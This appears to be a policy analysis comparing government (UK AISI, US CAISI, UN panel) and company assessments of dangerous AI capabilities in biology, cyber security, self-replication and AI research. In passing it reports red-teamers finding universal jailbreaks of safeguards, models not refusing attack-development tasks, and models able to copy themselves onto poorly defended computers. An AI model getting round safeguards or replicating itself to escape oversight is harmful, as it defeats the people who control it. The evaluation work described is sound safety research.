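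The cyber estimate does not apply to biology. For general capabilities, AISI used outside data to estimate that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to eight months in late 2025, and Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year. If biology is similar, a developer that adds safeguards because it cannot rule out a dangerous capability may delay misuse by only months. The safeguards cover only its own model, so once someone releases the weights of an equally capable one, people who want to misuse the capability can use that model without having to break the developer's safeguards.

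## How far the government and company findings are independent and agree

Agreement between the governments and the companies counts as confirmation only if they could have reached different conclusions. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous capability, and a test detects the capability 80% of the time when the model has it and gives a false alarm 20% of the time when it doesn't. One positive result raises the probability that the model has the capability to 80%. A positive result from a second, independent test of the same quality raises it to 94%, but a report that repeats the first result leaves it at 80%.

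### Access by agreement

AISI can test unreleased models only with their developers' permission. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), describes UK government agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere. Each agreement includes a commitment to work with AISI. A partnership with Google DeepMind includes shared data and joint publications, and AISI has worked with Anthropic on a study of corrupted training data. AISI therefore does joint research with some of the companies whose models it assesses.

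A company that disliked a published result could stop cooperating, and AISI would lose early access to the company's next model. This gives AISI a reason to be careful about what it publishes, though there is no public evidence that it has softened a finding. Beaumont says the companies keep cooperating because AISI's tests are rigorous and reproducible.

Close cooperation also improves some tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the company's work with AISI and its American counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). From May 2025, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its biological safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its monitoring systems. An outsider with an ordinary account would have had none of these and probably found fewer weaknesses.

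AISI writes its own biology and chemistry questions, so a high score on them is separate evidence from a company's own result. But the Trends Report omits AISI's assessments of models against the companies' thresholds, so readers would not know if AISI had privately concluded that a model had crossed a threshold its developer said it had not.

### The International Report's sources

Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside sources published by AI companies and preprints with at least half of their authors at for-profit AI companies. In the October 2025 update, all five sources for the list of ways AI might help make biological weapons have an asterisk. Four are the companies' cards for Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o1 and o3. The fifth is evidently OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, since the update cites the same source for OpenAI's decision about that model.

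Two of these cards also contain the cannot-rule-out conclusions on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent. The update's warning that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons is therefore based on much of the same evidence as Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements that they cannot rule this out. The virology test in which a model beat 94% of experts has no asterisk, so it is better evidence on this point than another system card would be.

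The cyber section of the update draws on a wider range of sources, including the NCSC, DARPA, university researchers and AISI's results from May 2024. It cites the NCSC, an academic paper and a post by Anthropic to support the finding that AI could not carry out a full attack without human guidance. The Anthropic post has no asterisk, apparently by mistake, so readers who rely on the asterisks will slightly underestimate the companies' contribution.

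The update relies on METR's time horizons to assess autonomy, and AISI used METR's method for its cyber trend. Any flaw in that method could affect both assessments in the same way.

### Outside tests in the companies' documents

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the model within a one-week window, with at least two or three days of red-teaming. CAISI examined whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and propose new ideas for biological threats, but the card does not include CAISI's findings. Anthropic did publish the view of another outside expert, who thought some of the model's ideas for enhanced biological threats were credible. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning sign.

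OpenAI says AISI sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The reports led to software fixes, changes in enforcement and further training of its classifiers. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of testing, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that triggered many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the test, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost access before finding one.

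CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and its demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. These findings concerned the product's safeguards and security. They did not establish whether either model had reached OpenAI's High threshold in biology, so that judgement remained OpenAI's own.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, has a section on AISI's tests of the model's cyber safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI could have prepared its safeguards for these queries, so using them makes the unfavourable result more convincing, although a test is usually less independent when the developer supplies the questions.

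Companies sometimes publish unwelcome advice. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had recommended against deploying an early version of the model. The recommendation became public because Anthropic chose to include it.

Findings depend less on the developer when the tester publishes its own report. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet after each institute ran its own tests. SecureBio published its results for two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, which it had access to for eight days in April 2026. The two versions beat every expert score on SecureBio's fixed biology questions, but the results on agent tasks were less conclusive.

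An outside test may also cover a different version of a model from the one the public gets. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic ran its final rounds of safety tests on the version it released. Outside testers with early access often cannot test that version.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI does not need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model, made by a company in Beijing, and ran it on its own servers. It also reproduced the developer's scores on two public tests to check that it had set the model up correctly.

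CAISI (2026) disagreed with the developer of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about how far it trailed American models. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI could reproduce DeepSeek's score on one public test, so the difference seems to come mainly from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on public science questions, but 44% to 78% on CAISI's unpublished programming test.

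CAISI combines its tests by estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI gives equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The eight-month lag therefore mostly measures general ability and does not directly measure help with biological weapons.

American companies' choice of tests could also bias their results, but the bias might be toward lower scores. DeepSeek wanted its model to look capable, whereas a company testing for dangerous capabilities may prefer a low score because a high one brings restrictions.

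CAISI has its own political standpoint. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates" when it released CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek models. CAISI also reports on how widely Chinese models are used and how heavily they censor answers, neither of which measures dangerous capability. In its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI guarded against one kind of bias by committing to a set of tests before seeing the results.

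CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. AISI found the same on 70 tasks of its own, and also found GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.3-Codex. The two institutes work together, so their findings are not fully independent, but agreement across different sets of tasks is stronger evidence than agreement between two reports that cite the same system card.

UK AISI and CAISI tested a third Chinese model, Kimi K3, together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was well behind the leading American models. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after a model first did so. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate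 anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the test shows that Kimi K3 can finish the attack but not how often.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that required it to develop a working attack. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though CAISI measured only how detailed its answers were and did not check whether they were correct.

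These results support AISI's view that open-weight models soon acquire capabilities that companies try to control in closed ones. They can't show whether Z.ai and the governments agree about GLM-5.2's dangers, because the company published no results on cyber capabilities or safeguards.

### The UN scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has a broader political base. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and include two scientists from China, two from the United States and one from Russia. The panel's *Preliminary Report* mainly warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. This is more pessimistic than AISI's account of progress in safeguards, but the two are compatible because safeguards can improve and still fall further behind.

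The panel ran no tests. Its charts of general progress use data from Epoch AI and METR. Its discussion of cyber security focuses on flaws found by new models such as Claude Mythos Preview, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It mentions biological threats only briefly. Bengio co-chairs the panel, and two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the October 2025 update. The panel's agreement with the other assessments shows that scientists from many countries accept the general picture, but adds little new evidence about dangerous capabilities.

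### Criticism and replies

The UN panel criticises the companies for setting their own thresholds without standard tests or outside verification. It says companies largely design the tests of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share. It argues that confidence in safety therefore depends largely on the developers' goodwill. The panel contrasts this with medicine and aviation, where independent assessors check products.

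The point about government experts is too broad in Britain's case, because AISI has tested more than 30 systems itself. The criticism of the thresholds is fair, because AISI does not publish its comparisons with those thresholds. Fortune also reported that Google and OpenAI had been criticized for publishing model cards late or not at all, which prevents even a basic comparison when a model is released.

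OpenAI had already argued for voluntary testing on the grounds that continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single test before release, because the developer can adjust the tester's access and fix problems as they appear. Its work with AISI supports this claim for safeguards. But that is not a reason for the company to make the final judgment on whether its model is dangerous.

The government assessments have weaknesses too. The October update opens with a chart of scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The research organisation FutureHouse has argued that about 30% of that exam's chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. If so, someone with perfect knowledge would score only about 70% in those subjects. Bengio and colleagues cite this analysis in discussing the known shortcomings of evaluations, but not beside the chart.

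The main weakness of AISI's Trends Report is that the public cannot use it to check any company's verdict, because it names no models.

### Do expert-level scores mean a threshold was crossed?

Someone could combine the government's scores and the companies' thresholds into an argument that the companies must have been wrong in 2025:

1. Models beat experts on tests of dangerous knowledge.
2. A model that beats experts on such tests can give an attacker the kind of help that the thresholds describe.
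3. The models had therefore crossed the thresholds.

The claim about the scores is largely true for written biology. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, reports that the model beat the human baseline on three of four sets of laboratory questions. On questions that called for unusual biological knowledge, it scored 52%, compared with 14% for people with biology doctorates who answered some of them. But the argument fails because it assumes that a high score means effective help for an attacker.

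Anthropic also gave the model to people with doctorate-level expertise and asked them to write a protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. They averaged 67%, 1.97 times the score of a group with only the internet. But their protocols still contained an average of 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18, and Anthropic says even one would probably make a protocol unworkable. The model did not reliably get its users through the whole task, even though it had beaten experts on questions.

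This does not show that the model was safe. Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of more than twice the control group's score would be an important warning sign. The control group must have averaged about 34%, so the uplift would have passed that mark if the group with Claude had scored just over one percentage point higher. The trial concerned Anthropic's higher threshold, for help to experts, and the company called its mark highly conservative. The argument from expert scores does not prove that the model crossed a threshold, but the model came too close to the mark for the concern to be dismissed.

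The same argument is stronger in cyber security, because a model can carry out an attack by itself. Even there, performing single tasks at expert level in 2025 was not the same as carrying out a complete attack.

### Were the government trends alarmist?

The opposite argument uses the companies' verdicts to dismiss the government's findings:

1. The government assessments say that dangerous capabilities are rising quickly.
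2. The companies found that their models had not crossed the danger thresholds.
3. A rise in capability is not alarming while models remain below those thresholds.
4. The government assessments are therefore alarmist.

The claim about the companies' findings is false for several of the leading models in biology, because their developers said they could not rule out a dangerous capability. It is true of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's conclusions on cyber security in 2025, and of all three companies' conclusions on AI research. But the argument still fails in those domains, because a threshold does not measure the rate of progress, and capabilities below it can be improving fast enough to cross it soon. OpenAI placed GPT-5 below High in cyber security in August 2025, and about a year later it rated Astra Critical.

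A verdict of "not crossed" can also rest on weaker evidence than it used to. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It had previously relied on tests that its models failed, but Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached the limits on those tests, scoring 60.4% on one set where the limit was 60%. Anthropic therefore also relied on its general impressions and on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could do the whole job. Their view was plausible, but outsiders can check it less easily than a failed test.

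AISI's Trends Report never said that a company's threshold had been crossed. Critics have a better case against some of its wording, such as the heading that put chemistry on a par with biology. Its measurements were not alarmist, and in cyber security they gave more warning of what followed than the companies' conclusions alone.

### The domains compared

In 2026, companies extended their stronger protections to more models. In March, OpenAI applied the High cyber safeguards it had first used for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. In May, it also applied them to GPT-5.5 Instant, the first Instant model it treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

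To support releasing Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview and that the risk of catastrophe remained low "given our current mitigations". The comparison could not justify a general release by itself, because Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview.

The last column of this table shows what the companies' safety claims mainly depend on now.

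| Domain | Government finding in 2025 | Company conclusion in 2025 | Position in late 2026 | Basis of the safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Models beat experts on written questions and helped novices write protocols | All three companies could not rule out danger for at least one model; Google later cleared its model | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching its threshold for known weapons, but says Claude Mythos 5.2 has not reached the one for novel weapons | Safeguards for known weapons; inability for novel ones |
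| Chemical weapons | Models were catching up with experts; few published results | The same decisions as for biology, mostly on biological evidence | Anthropic's thresholds still cover chemical weapons, but outside evidence remains thin | Mainly safeguards, with little separate evidence |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No results in either assessment | Anthropic and Google included them in their wider weapons thresholds | Anthropic's threshold for known weapons no longer includes them | Unclear; the two assessments offer no measurements to check |
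| Cyber security | The best models did half of apprentice-level tasks but could not sustain a whole attack | OpenAI and Google found their models below the main thresholds; Anthropic had no formal one | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical, and two models have completed AISI's better-protected range | Safeguards and restricted access |
| Self-replication | Two models passed 60% on separate tasks, but were unlikely to succeed in real conditions | Anthropic and OpenAI no longer used it to decide on releases | Models can copy an open-weight model to a poorly defended computer | No formal claim from Anthropic or OpenAI; outside evidence suggests a remaining inability to survive undetected |
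| AI research | Models did over 40% of software tasks of an hour or more; nobody measured the effect on the pace of research | All three companies found their thresholds uncrossed | Anthropic says it has met its threshold for faster progress; Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October | Inability in 2025; at Anthropic, now a judgement about the risk from its current models, based largely on company records |
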